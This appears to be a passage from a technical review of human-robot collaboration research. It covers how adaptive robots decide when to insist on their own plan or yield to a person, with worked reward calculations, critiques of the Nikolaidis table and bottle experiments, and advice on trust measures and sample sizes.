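In the table task, α is the chance that someone will switch, but it doesn't explain why. A person who keeps turning the wrong way may be stubborn or may not know about the robot's sensor. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) proposes an alternative model in which people learn what the robot can do and then choose their own best response. In this model, α is the probability that they learn from what they have just seen.

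They tested it with 60 people who each cleared a table with a robot over three rounds, scoring a point for each object that ended up in a bin. The robot had two weaknesses that the participants did not know about. It could knock a bin of cups off the table when reaching for the nearer bottle, and it could not lift the farther bottle unless someone emptied it first. When the robot went for both bottles, the team scored 0 if the person had prepared for neither problem and 4 if they had prepared for both. People who saw the robot knock over the bin would learn to move the bin, but not to empty the farther bottle.

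A robot using the new model tried both bottles in the first round, accepting a likely score of 0 so that the person would see both problems. The comparison robot assumed that people who learned anything would learn everything, so it began with the nearer bottle, which carried a smaller penalty, and tried both in the second round. Six of the ten people in one of the groups working with this robot had not realised that the bottle needed emptying. Teams with the new model scored 42% more on average when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them after each round and told the robot. The model still overestimated how fast people learn. It assumed a 90% chance of learning from a single failure, but only 73% of participants responded correctly in the second round.

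Hearing about a robot's abilities can affect a person differently from seeing them. In the study of verbal communication, one version of the robot could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", to try to raise the person's α. Of the participants who worked with this robot, 79% adopted its plan, not significantly more than the 60% who adopted the silent robot's. Some did not believe its claim, and one commented that "he thinks that he knows better than me".

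In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a household robot that negotiates with people over who does what. At each step, a language model estimates from the conversation so far the probability that the person will agree to help. The robot divides the person's effort by this probability and compares the result with its own effort. Suppose a step would take the person 20 seconds and the robot counts their time double, so their effort is 40, while the robot's own effort would be 120. At a probability of 0.8, the person's effort becomes 50 and the robot asks for help. At 0.2, it becomes 200 and the robot does the step itself.

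In one exchange, a participant told the robot to open a package with scissors. The robot replied that it could bring the scissors but couldn't use them, and the participant agreed to do the cutting. If the robot had treated the participant's first answer as evidence of a fixed trait, it would have given up too early. Across trials with 18 people, the robot completed 78% of the tasks, against 28% for a language model working alone. That comparison does not isolate the value of estimating willingness, because the language model also lacked information about what the robot couldn't do. The estimate is also of willingness to help, which may differ from willingness to change plans. A person may gladly fetch scissors for a robot but refuse to change their plan.

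### When the person's plan is not on the list

Designers must specify the modes in the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model in advance. They can write them by hand, derive them from recorded demonstrations or predict them with a planner. Even with a good list, the model can't represent someone who abandons their plan for an unrelated one of their own, because it allows the person to switch only to the robot's mode, apart from the occasional random action.

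*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a kitchen with 30 recipes. The robot keeps several sets of the person's past actions that might still belong to the current recipe. If no set fits any recipe once the latest action is added, the robot concludes that the person has changed their mind. For example, someone who has been making a salad and then picks up chocolate has probably moved on to something else. The robot then looks for earlier actions that still fit, starting with those useful in many recipes, so that it doesn't have to discard them all. It also does jobs that are useful in many recipes itself, so that the person's remaining actions reveal more about the new one. The method found the new goal faster than the three alternatives it was tested against. It requires a complete list of possible goals, and it has no equivalent of α because the robot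 never tries to change the person's choice.

*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) does not estimate willingness. The robot keeps adjusting its plan to what the person does and counts how often they depart from the behaviour its task requires. If someone keeps placing objects along a diagonal, for example, the robot looks for a way to finish its task around them. It asks them to change only when they depart more often than a threshold the designer sets, although it always warns about unsafe actions. This avoids misjudging someone's willingness from as little as two clicks, but the robot may spend a long time working around a person who would have changed at the first request.

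## Choosing when to insist and when to yield

To choose its next action, the robot has to consider the person's estimated adaptability and weigh the better result against the steps lost in getting there. The person's next click may also change the estimate. In the table study, Nikolaidis and colleagues handle both the tradeoff and the changing estimate with a mixed-observability Markov decision process that includes adaptability, α, as a part of the state the robot can't see.

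The visible part consists of the table's orientation and the mode each partner followed on each of the last three steps, which gives 734 combinations. With five possible values of α, the model has 5 × 734 = 3,670 states. The model for the bottle task is smaller, with 5 × 2 × 52 = 520 states. Its 52 visible states record the arm's position and latest movement, and its hidden part covers α and which of the two bottles the user wants.

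Treating the visible and hidden parts separately can greatly reduce the number of probabilities a robot must track. Ong, Png and colleagues, in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, give the example of an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations. If the vehicle is uncertain about all three, its belief consists of 12,500 probabilities. With an accurate pressure sensor and gyroscope, it is uncertain only about its horizontal position, so 100 probabilities are enough. The table robot observes everything except α, so it needs only five probabilities.

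Solving such a model produces a rule called the robot's *policy*. In the table study, the policy maximises the expected reward, which the team earns only for reaching one of the two orientations. A *discount factor* γ, a number below one, shrinks the reward with each step, so finishing sooner is worth more. Both studies used policies computed in advance with *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008), a solver that samples the beliefs a robot could reach by acting almost optimally and tightens the upper and lower bounds on its expected reward. During the task, the robot only has to look up an action and update its belief.

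Designers choose the reward that a robot maximises. Milli and colleagues' robot tried to maximise the person's reward and treated orders as evidence about it. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), a robot assistant also maximises the person's reward, but a robot that acts as an equal partner maximises a different one. The table robot is such a partner, so the person's preference influences it only by affecting what the person will do next.

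### Disagreement as a way of learning

In the table experiments, the robot always starts by turning the table its own way and continues until it is confident that the person won't adapt. This gives a flexible person the chance to switch and is the only way for the robot to learn about α. If the robot complies from the start, it can't tell a person with α = 0 from a person with α = 1, because both carry on as before.

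The same reasoning can make a robot disagree with someone who is right. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in a task with several stages, such as carrying a table across a room and then down a narrow corridor, a clash may be less harmful in one stage than in another. The robot might therefore oppose the person in the less harmful stage to learn how they would respond in the other, even if they are already doing the best thing. The person would experience this as pointless obstruction, but the table model penalizes only the delay.

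In the bottle task described by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot can test the user more gently by first moving its arm straight ahead, between the bottles, and watching whether the user keeps pushing left. The earlier calculations showed that this gives weaker evidence than a clear move to the right, but it brings the arm closer to both bottles.

Robots can also learn about people without opposing them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot steer the work towards moments when the person's next action will reveal their goal. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both mix batter, so the robot can't distinguish the two goals until it sees what the person does with the batter afterwards. The robot measures how much the likely next actions differ between each pair of goals,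 then plans towards states where the total difference is large while still making progress on the meal. In cooking tasks with up to 30 possible meals, it inferred the goal earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. The method assumes the person keeps one goal throughout, so the robot can't use it to learn whether they would change their mind.

### Why a steered robot needs a penalty

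When both partners move the table, the discount factor is enough to make the robot yield to a stubborn person. Suppose the two orientations are worth 11 and 10 and γ is 0.95 (invented figures for this task). Yielding at once earns 10, leaving aside the turns that the team has to make in either case. Each step of deadlock multiplies the eventual reward by 0.95. If the robot insists until the person gives in, its expected reward is

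11 × 0.95α / (0.05 + 0.95α)

This comes to 10.45 for α = 1, about 9.1 for α = 0.25, and 0 for α = 0, where the table never moves. Insisting is better than yielding when α is above 0.53. With γ = 0.99, delay matters less and the threshold falls to 0.10. The designer's choice of discount factor therefore determines how long the robot keeps insisting, even though the model has no explicit penalty for disagreement.

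A joystick user can't hold up the robot in this way, so the bottle study needs an explicit penalty for disagreement. Nikolaidis and colleagues give the robot a reward of 11 for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other. At every step before that, the robot loses 0.32 multiplied by the probability that the user thinks it is going for the bottle they don't want. It loses the full 0.32 if it clearly moves towards that bottle, and 0.16 if it moves straight ahead and the user thinks either bottle is equally likely. The robot can therefore reduce its penalty by moving ambiguously as well as by yielding.

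Insisting can gain at most 1, the difference between 11 and 10. If the user switches with probability α at each step, the disagreement lasts 1/α steps on average and costs 0.32/α. Insisting to the end therefore pays only when

0.32/α < 1, or α > 0.32

A user with α = 0.5 takes two steps on average to switch, at a cost of 0.64, so insisting is worthwhile. A user with α = 0.25 takes four steps on average, at a cost of 1.28, so yielding is better.

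This sketch assumes that the robot knows α and never gives up. In practice, it can learn from the user's first response and stop if it meets resistance, which can make insisting worthwhile even when α is unknown. Suppose the robot starts with equal odds on the five values of α and can read the user's choice clearly from each push. The average α is 0.5, so one step of insisting gains 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18 on average. If the user holds firm, the average α falls to 0.25, another step would lose 0.07 on average, and the robot should yield. A robot that had to commit to insisting for up to six steps would lose 0.11 on average, mainly because it would lose 1.92 with a user who never switches, so it would do better not to insist at all.

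The sketch also leaves out the distance to the bottle. Once the arm is within three steps of the better bottle, the total penalty for finishing is at most 0.96, less than the gain of 1, so the robot does better to continue even if it is certain that the user will never switch. This explains why the arm sometimes took the wrong bottle for simulated users with α = 0. Unlike the deadlock at the table, the penalty doesn't give the user a veto, and the robot will override them whenever the gain exceeds the total penalty.

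The third omission is the user's uncertainty about where the arm is heading. When the arm moves straight ahead, the penalty and the chance of a switch are both halved. The threshold stays at 0.32, but the disagreement takes longer to resolve.

### Obedient and fixed robots as special cases

The bottle model can also produce an obedient or a fixed robot. The designer makes the robot obedient by setting α to 0 and giving both bottles the same reward. The robot then predicts that no user will switch and gets no extra reward for disagreeing, so it infers which bottle the user wants and helps them reach it. Nikolaidis and colleagues programmed their experiment's obedient robot this way. Setting α to 0 would not be enough by itself, because a robot with rewards of 11 and 10 for the two bottles would still override the user during the last three steps.

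The designer can make the robot fixed by either removing the penalty or setting α to 1. Without the penalty, the joystick does not affect the reward. With α set to 1, the robot's model predicts that every user will switch after one clear disagreement, which would lower the reward by only 0.32. If the user keeps pushing left, the model includes no lower value of α that could explain it, so it interprets the pushes as slips of the joystick and the arm continues to the right.

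A designer can end up with a fixed robot through either of two mistakes, giving no weight to the user's objections or assuming that the user will soon stop objecting. Even a designer who cares about users could make the second mistake by overestimating how readily they adapt.

### Setting the price of disagreement

The threshold for α is the penalty divided by the gain from the better plan. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 0.1 would make the robot insist with anyone whose α is above 0.1, and with a penalty of 1 or more it would never gain by insisting. If the better bottle were worth 50 more instead of 1 more, the original penalty of 0.32 would give a threshold of 0.0064, and the robot would override almost everyone. That might be right if the wrong bottle would explode, but it would be hard to defend if the gain were larger only because the designer had changed the scale of the rewards.

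In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) find that the right penalty for overrides is hard to guess because it varies with the task and the scale of the rewards. They propose limiting how often the assistant overrides the user instead. In one version, the assistant has a fixed budget of overrides for each attempt at the task and must accept the user's actions once the budget runs out. In the other, the designer sets an acceptable rate, and the system adjusts the penalty during training to meet it. With a limit of 10%, each override raises the penalty by 0.9 units and each step without one lowers it by 0.1 units, so the penalty settles where the assistant overrides one action in ten.

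In tests with simulated users in two video games, both methods got better scores with fewer overrides than an earlier method. A limit like "override no more than one command in ten" is easier to discuss with users than a penalty of 0.32. But such a limit treats an override that the user doesn't notice the same as one that defeats the purpose of the task.

Designers can also try out different settings on people. Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, studied a controller that pushes on a person's hand through a stylus to help them follow a moving target. Its cost includes a term that grows with the difference between the robot's action and the person's command, multiplied by a softness setting, τ. At τ = 0, the controller pulls towards the target regardless of the command, and as τ increases, it comes closer to simply passing the command through. Twelve people each tracked the target for 60 seconds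 at eight settings, including one with no assistance. Four of them show the pattern:

| Setting | Average error | Sense of agency (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | about 9 mm | 2.7 | 43.9 |
| τ = 2 | about 9 mm | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| τ = 8 | about 14 mm | 6.2 | 57.8 |
| No assistance | about 15 mm | 6.4 | 65.0 |

Moving from τ = 0 to τ = 2 doubled people's sense of agency without reducing accuracy. Raising τ further increased their sense of agency slightly, but they tracked less well and found the task harder. A designer who tested only the two extremes would have missed the best setting. However, everyone in this study was trying to follow the same target as the controller. How people feel about a robot that pushes too hard towards a shared goal may not predict how they feel about one that takes the wrong bottle.

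Loss of control is also a risky measure of displeasure. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), people felt less in control as the robot became more autonomous, yet they ranked the more autonomous of two shared-control methods higher. Full autonomy was also the fastest of the four methods tested, so some users may accept less control in return for speed. A penalty based only on lost control would push the designer towards the shared-control method that people ranked lower.

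*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that robots that often override people without a clear justification can frustrate them and erode their trust. The bottle study's penalty is the same whether or not the user understands why the arm is heading elsewhere, so it gives the robot no incentive to explain itself.

The downside of insisting may also change as people get used to a robot. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes drivers who slow down the first few times a self-driving car merges in front of them but later speed up to block it. A policy based on a fixed α doesn't account for this change, so the robot can insist too often with someone it will meet again.

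### Insisting in order to show the person something

Someone may also prefer the worse plan because they don't know what the robot can do. In the table-clearing game with the bin of cups and the full bottle, α is the chance that the person learns from the robot's latest action. Someone with a high α may therefore still be unwilling to follow the robot just to go along with it.

Nikolaidis and colleagues give both partners the same reward, the number of objects in the bins, but only the robot knows all of these values at the start:

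| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the farther bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bottles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Takes both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person sees no reason to do more than clear the cups. If there is only one round, the robot should therefore leave the bottles alone and take the 2 points. But if it does this every round, the person learns nothing and the team never gets more than 2 points.

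With three rounds and the study's α of 0.9, a robot that tries for both bottles every time has an expected reward of 0 in the first round, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, since a person who didn't learn from the first round has another chance to learn in the second. The total is 7.56, compared with 6.78 for taking the nearer bottle every time and 6 for leaving the bottles alone. This is why the robot in the study began by trying for both bottles, even though that fails in the first round.

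The comparison robot, which assumed that one lesson would teach people everything, calculated that starting with the nearer bottle would yield 8.56 points. If people learn only about the action they have just seen, the same plan yields 4.6, because they still don't know to empty the farther bottle when the robot first reaches for it.

A lesson is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to benefit from it. With only two rounds, trying for both bottles yields 3.6, while leaving them alone yields 4. With three rounds, teaching is the better choice only if α is above about 0.63. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove a related result for any number of rounds, provided that the robot can tell whether the person has learned. Once the person understands one of the robot's actions, the best policy is to repeat the best action they already understand and never teach a new one, so any worthwhile lesson comes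 first.

This result also makes planning much easier. If the robot can't tell whether the person has learned, each of its actions can be in one of three conditions: not yet tried, tried but perhaps not understood, or understood. Three actions give 27 combinations, and 20 give about 3.5 billion. When the robot can observe learning, for example by asking, it doesn't have to search all the combinations.

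To test whether the advantage depended on this task, the researchers simulated 1,000 randomly generated reward tables for each number of rounds. The robot that assumed people learn about one action at a time did better over a wide range of task lengths. Its lead shrank in very long tasks, where people eventually learned everything with either robot.

Participants in the experiment got more help than the model accounts for. When the robot failed to lift the bottle, the experimenter told them that its motors had exceeded their limits and briefly explained how this depends on distance and force. Without the explanation, fewer people might have worked out that they should empty the bottle. The model also counts only the objects in the bins, so a deliberate failure loses the robot some points in that round, but there is no further penalty for looking incompetent. If people respond by relying on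 the robot less, it will overestimate the value of failing deliberately.

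## Testing an adaptive robot against obedient and fixed ones

Whether a policy like the table robot's works depends on how real people react to it, so Nikolaidis and colleagues ran two experiments, one with the table and one with the bottles. Each compared an adaptive robot with a fixed one and with one that followed the person's preference. The researchers wanted the adaptive robot to persuade more people to adopt the better plan without losing their trust.

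### Carrying the table

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the table experiment online. They recruited adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $0.50 each. Participants first chose their preferred orientation. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who already preferred the robot's orientation or failed an attention check. That left 69 people, each of whom had worked with only one robot.

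The fixed robot always turned the table clockwise, while the adaptive robot used the policy described above. The third robot learned the person's preference through *cross-training*, in which the partners swap roles. In the first round, it turned the table towards its own preferred orientation. In the second, the person took the robot's role and demonstrated what they wanted. The robot followed that preference only in the third round, but it was still the closest thing to an obedient robot in the experiment. Participants with the fixed or adaptive robot did the task twice.

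In the last round, 57% of people with the adaptive robot finished in the better orientation, compared with 26% with the preference-learning robot (p = 0.036). Everyone with the fixed robot finished there because they had no alternative.

Participants then rated ten statements on a five-point scale. Those with the adaptive robot agreed more strongly that "HERB is trustworthy" than those with the fixed robot (p = 0.048). The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the team's performance or in how well they felt they had collaborated. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a few minutes on a web page may be too short to affect satisfaction. In the written comments, 20% of the fixed robot's partners criticised its behaviour, some calling it badly designed. Of the adaptive robot's partners, 26% wrote that it had anticipated or understood what they wanted.

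These results are fragile. The percentages correspond to 13 and 6 people in groups of 23. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better than the chi-square test the researchers used, gives p = 0.07 for these counts. If just one of the 13 had kept their own orientation, the chi-square test would also have given p = 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the adaptive robot's advantage runs from about 3 to 57 percentage points.

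The trust result is no stronger. The researchers predicted that people would rate the adaptive robot higher on trust and satisfaction, and compared ratings of three statements. Only one difference was significant, with a p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for three comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.017, and the result would no longer be significant.

### Taking the bottles

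In the second experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues had 51 local people steer a real robot arm with a joystick. Each person practised twice, chose a bottle and then did the task three times with one of the three robots. The researchers treated the bottle the person had not chosen as the better one. This time, the comparison robot was obedient from the start.

| | Fixed robot | Adaptive robot | Obedient robot |
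|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Took the better bottle at least once | All | 12 | 2 |
| Took the better bottle in the last trial | All | 9 | 2 at most |
| Average score per trial | 11 | 10.25 to 10.69 | 10.04 to 10.12 |
| Trust (1–5) | Lower than adaptive (p = 0.010) | 3.94 | Not significantly different from adaptive |

The score was 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other. The ranges in the table show the average scores that are possible given the counts. All the differences in score were statistically significant.

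The behavioural result is much firmer than the one from the table. Twelve of 16 people moved to the other bottle at least once with the adaptive robot, compared with 2 of 17 with the obedient one (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.001). Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. A robot that persists for a few steps can evidently change what many people do, at least when they have little reason to care. However, three of the twelve had gone back to their own bottle by the last trial.

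### What the performance scores measure

The study's design largely determined in advance how the three robots would rank on performance. In a later summary, Nikolaidis and colleagues write that the robot that ignores the user achieves the maximum performance "by definition". A robot that did the opposite of what each participant asked would have scored a perfect 11 without any information about the bottles. The adaptive robot's score depended only on how many people gave way. Likewise, the 57% in the table task is the share of people the robot persuaded.

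The score also leaves out the bottle robot's penalty of up to 0.32 for each step of disagreement. Suppose a user objects for four steps while a fixed arm goes straight to the bottle it rates higher. At the maximum penalty, the trial is worth 11 − 4 × 0.32 = 9.72, less than the 10 an obedient robot earns by taking the worse bottle. With enough stubborn users, the fixed robot would come last instead of first.

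Even on the researchers' own measure, the best and worst results differ by one point in eleven. The significance tests can't show whether that difference matters, because they use only the order of the scores. The p-values would be identical if the worse bottle had been worth 1 point instead of 10.

Neither experiment included a case where the person's plan was better than the robot's. At the fork in the earlier example, more than a third of the robot's overrides were mistakes, and a test in which the robot is always right can't show how such mistakes affect performance or trust. Both experiments also studied only cases where the person and the robot disagreed. If half of all people would have picked the better orientation anyway, the table robot's gain of 31 percentage points among the rest would average out to about 15 points across everyone.

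### Whether people trusted the adaptive robot as much

In the bottle experiment, the obedient robot got the highest trust ratings, but the adaptive robot's were not significantly lower. Nikolaidis and colleagues say the adaptive robot retained a high level of trust. Its average rating of 3.94 is high, but a non-significant difference between groups of 16 and 17 is weak evidence that people trusted the two robots equally.

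The reported standard error of 0.18 for 16 people implies a standard deviation of about 0.72. If the obedient robot's ratings were equally spread, and the adaptive robot really lowered trust by 0.4 points, an experiment of this size would detect the loss only about a third of the time. The usual test rejects the assumption of no difference only if there is enough evidence against it, so a small study will tend to find "no difference" even when there is one.

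A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The test then starts from the assumption that the new robot is worse by at least that margin, and it succeeds only if the data rule this out. In practice, they can calculate the 95% confidence interval for the new robot's rating minus the old one's and check that the whole interval lies above minus the margin. With a margin of 0.5, some invented results would come out as follows:

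| Difference in trust | 95% confidence interval | Usual test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.7 to 0.5 | No significant difference | Fails |
| −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.2 | No significant difference | Passes |
| −0.3 | −0.45 to −0.15 | Significantly worse | Passes |

If a paper reported only the usual test, readers couldn't distinguish the first two rows. In the third row, people definitely trust the new robot less, but the difference is within the limit the researchers had set in advance.

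Nikolaidis and colleagues used a test of this kind, with a margin of 0.5, to compare the adaptive robot with the preference-learning one in the table experiment. The adaptive robot passed the test for trustworthiness (p < 0.001), the quality of its actions and the quality of the collaboration. It also passed for perceived intelligence and satisfaction with its performance, but these two results were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

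The same test would probably have failed in the bottle experiment. With groups of 16 and 17 people and a standard deviation of 0.72, the confidence interval extends 0.51 points either side of the observed difference. Even if the averages had been identical, the lower limit would have been −0.51, just outside the margin, and the adaptive robot's average was below the obedient robot's. The claim that an adaptive robot keeps people's trust therefore rests mainly on the table experiment, in which people clicking buttons on a web page rated one statement. The questionnaire had a second trust item, "I trusted HERB to do the right thing at the right time". The researchers later combined both items to measure trust in the bottle experiment, but they based the table result on the first alone. The preference-learning robot's trust rating was also easier to match because that robot had opposed its partners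 in the first round and then made them swap roles. A robot that obeyed from the start might have earned more trust.

A margin of 0.5 is also generous. It would allow half the participants to drop from "agree" to "neutral", and in the bottle experiment it equals about 0.7 standard deviations. The margin should at least be smaller than the loss of trust that a fixed robot causes, or a robot that people distrust as much as the fixed one could pass. To measure that loss, researchers need to include a fixed robot in the experiment, even if its performance score is predictable.

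The bottle experiment's comparison with the fixed robot has a separate problem, because the groups may have received different instructions. Nikolaidis and colleagues report telling people in the adaptive and obedient groups that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they do not report telling the fixed group. If those 18 people got no warning, they may have thought an arm that ignored the joystick was broken. Some of the difference in trust between the fixed and adaptive robots could then come from the warning rather than the robots' behaviour.

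Nikolaidis and colleagues tested trust more strictly in their later study of verbal communication, using an *equivalence test*, which requires the confidence interval to stay within the margin in both directions. People's trust in the robot that gave spoken commands was equivalent to their trust in the silent one, again with a margin of 0.5. The test did not show equivalence for the robot that said it knew the best way of doing the task. All three robots were adaptive, so the study did not compare them with an obedient or a fixed one.

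### Replications and similar experiments

No independent team appears to have published a replication of either experiment by December 2026. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025) reviews 77 reports, published up to January 2024, on people and machines adapting to each other, including the original group's papers on the table task. The closest thing to a replication comes from the original group. In its verbal study, which used the same online task, 60% of people switched to the silent adaptive robot's plan, and 47% followed that robot in the first part of a follow-up experiment with repeated trials. The figure of 57% is therefore about right for this task and this kind of participant. Neither study included the preference-learning robot, so nobody knows whether the 26% figure would also replicate.

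The lack of replications is typical of research on human-robot interaction. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* attributes it largely to the variety of robots in use, many of them expensive or proprietary. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, warn that user studies in the field may share the problems that have led to failed replications in other behavioural sciences. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a study in which people who were involved in a robot's actions trusted it more, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger sample.

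Two more recent projects tested something similar. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), people steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery squares. The person and the robot could each see only whether neighbouring squares were slippery, and both were sometimes wrong. The robot could carry out the person's move, block it or make a different one.

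In the first study, 29 people played two rounds with each of five robots. One never intervened, two blocked bad moves, and two took control by replacing bad moves. One robot of each intervening type also explained its actions. All four intervening robots scored better than the one that never intervened, and the two that took control scored best. Explanations did not improve the score. Most people's first choice was the robot that blocked moves and explained why, and most ranked the robot that took control without explanation last, despite its high score.

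The second study tested an adaptive robot that estimated how likely each person was to comply. The main comparison was a robot that followed a simple rule, intervening when a move looked bad and giving way if the person persisted. The 25 people included in the analysis scored higher with the adaptive robot, trusted it more and were more willing to comply with it, and 68% ranked it first. This is better evidence for the value of estimating people's willingness to comply than either of the original experiments, because the rule-based robot also gave way to people who persisted, but without estimating this. The study had no obedient robot, so it can't show whether people trust an adaptive robot as much as one that always does what they ask.

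*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies for a self-driving car in a driving simulator. Thirty people each drove through 20 encounters with each version of the car as it tried to merge into their lane. One version was predictable and accommodating, another was assertive and hard to predict, and the third switched between the two, becoming assertive when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

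The switching car held drivers back about as well as the assertive one did. Its median trust rating was 3 out of 7, compared with 2 for the assertive car and 5 for the accommodating one. As in the bottle experiment, people trusted the adaptive version more than the insistent one, but here they trusted it much less than the accommodating version. One possible explanation is that the car and driver were competing for the same stretch of road, so the car could succeed only at the driver's expense. Another is that the car became more assertive with people who refused to yield, whereas the table and bottle robots gave in to them. Trust was again measured with a single statement, this time about whether the car would behave safely.

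There is even less evidence on outright disobedience. Hornig and Mirsky say their game makes it possible to study people's trust in a system that deliberately overrides them, but they do not report having done such studies.

### Designing a better test

A sound test needs an obedient robot that follows the person from the first step, and a fixed robot to show how much insisting can reduce trust. Two more comparisons would make the result more useful. One is a robot that insists for two steps with everybody and then yields. The adaptive table robot treats a completely stubborn partner this way, so an experiment without this comparison can't show that estimating adaptability adds anything. The other is an obedient robot that shares what it knows, for example by explaining that its sensor faces the wrong way, and then does what the person decides. It would show how often an override is needed.

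For a robot arm steered by joystick, the experiment should also include manual control. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) included it when comparing assistance methods with 12 people. Eleven preferred the proposed method, and the twelfth preferred steering the arm without help. Eight gave the lowest rank to a method that users said "often resisted their inputs". Without a manual option, researchers might identify the best assistance method but not learn whether people would prefer no assistance.

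Every group needs the same instructions, including any warning that the robot may not obey, and the same number of rounds before the final measurement.

The performance measure should have consequences that participants can see and care about. Natarajan and colleagues' game is a good model. Each round started at 80 points. Players lost 1 point for each step, 10 for each fall into a hole and 2 for each use of an accurate sensor, and gained 30 for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal in 20 steps with one fall and three sensor uses therefore scored 80 − 20 − 10 − 6 + 30 = 74. The person and the robot both knew the rules, and either could be wrong about the best move. With a real table, researchers could count collisions with the door frame, time the task, and pay a bonus that depends on both. They should also include rounds in which the robot's information is wrong and the person's plan is better.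 An adaptive robot should lose points in these rounds if it talks people into a worse plan, and researchers should report the results separately.

Measuring trust requires several items and more than one kind of measure. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) collected trust ratings during the task and at its end, along with a standard trust questionnaire. It also counted how many times people agreed with the robot's recommendation and used a scale to measure how far they intended to rely on it. Agreement is a poor measure for a robot that overrides people, because they may go along with it only to get the job finished. A better behavioural measure would be to let participants choose which robot to use for a final round that counts towards their bonus. This would also give them something to lose, which the definition of trust requires and the web-page experiments lacked.

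The researchers should fix their criteria for success before collecting data. A reasonable standard is that the adaptive robot performs better than the obedient one and that people's trust in it is lower by no more than a stated margin. The number of participants needed depends heavily on the true size of the effects. The figures below assume a separate group of people for each robot and, for trust, the standard deviation of 0.72 from the bottle experiment. *Power* is the chance that the test succeeds if the assumption in the first column is true.

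| What is true | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 57% reach the better plan, against 26% | 39 | 51 |
| 41% reach the better plan, against 26% | 155 | 206 |
| Trust is equal, margin 0.5 | 33 | 44 |
| Trust is 0.2 lower, margin 0.5 | 91 | 122 |

Planning for 80% power on each test is not enough when both have to succeed. If the two results are independent, the chance of passing both is only 64%, compared with 81% at 90% power. The second and fourth rows are also safer to plan for, since small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, and an override could easily reduce trust a little. Researchers who are confident that the performance gain is large but want to allow for a drop of 0.2 in trust would need three groups of 122, or 366 people, about seven times as many as took part in the bottle experiment.

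Few studies in this field are anywhere near that size. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at leading human-computer interaction venues, with three quarters of the studies using 46 or fewer. A post hoc power analysis in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) found that an experiment with 25 people would clearly support one of its main hypotheses only 41% of the time.

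Researchers need fewer participants if each person works with every robot, as in the studies by Natarajan and Mun and their colleagues, because each participant serves as their own comparison. But experience with one robot affects behaviour towards the next. For example, someone who has just seen one robot give way has good reason to hold out against another. Varying the order spreads this effect evenly across the robots but doesn't remove it, which is why Nikolaidis and colleagues used separate groups.

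A cheap online pilot can show whether a full experiment is feasible. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used ratings of videos to estimate how many people a study with a real robot would need. Comparing a robot that gave social cues with one that didn't would take 22 people, but distinguishing the effect of spoken cues from that of body language would take 6,902, a clear sign that the second question needed a different design. Video ratings can't replace the experiment, though, because a person who watches a robot arm ignore someone else's joystick may react less strongly than the person holding it.

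The experiment must also last long enough for people to get used to the robot. People had two rounds with the adaptive robot in the table experiment and three in the bottle experiment. Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet the same self-driving car 36 times, and people gave way to it significantly less at the end than at the start. The simulator drivers had practised to expert scores before meeting the car, so better driving is unlikely to explain the change.

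Finally, the participants should include the robot's intended users. Someone who relies on a robot arm every day has more at stake in controlling it than a visitor to a laboratory. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm that was either manually controlled or fully autonomous. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but at the end of the three weeks, average satisfaction was higher with manual control.

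## Planning for repeated work with the same person

A person who resists an adaptive robot for a few steps gets their way, and they may remember this the next time they work with it. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected this memory to help the robot. They reasoned that stubborn people would trust the robot more after it gave in, and that people who trusted it more would be more willing to follow it.

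### What people learn when the robot yields

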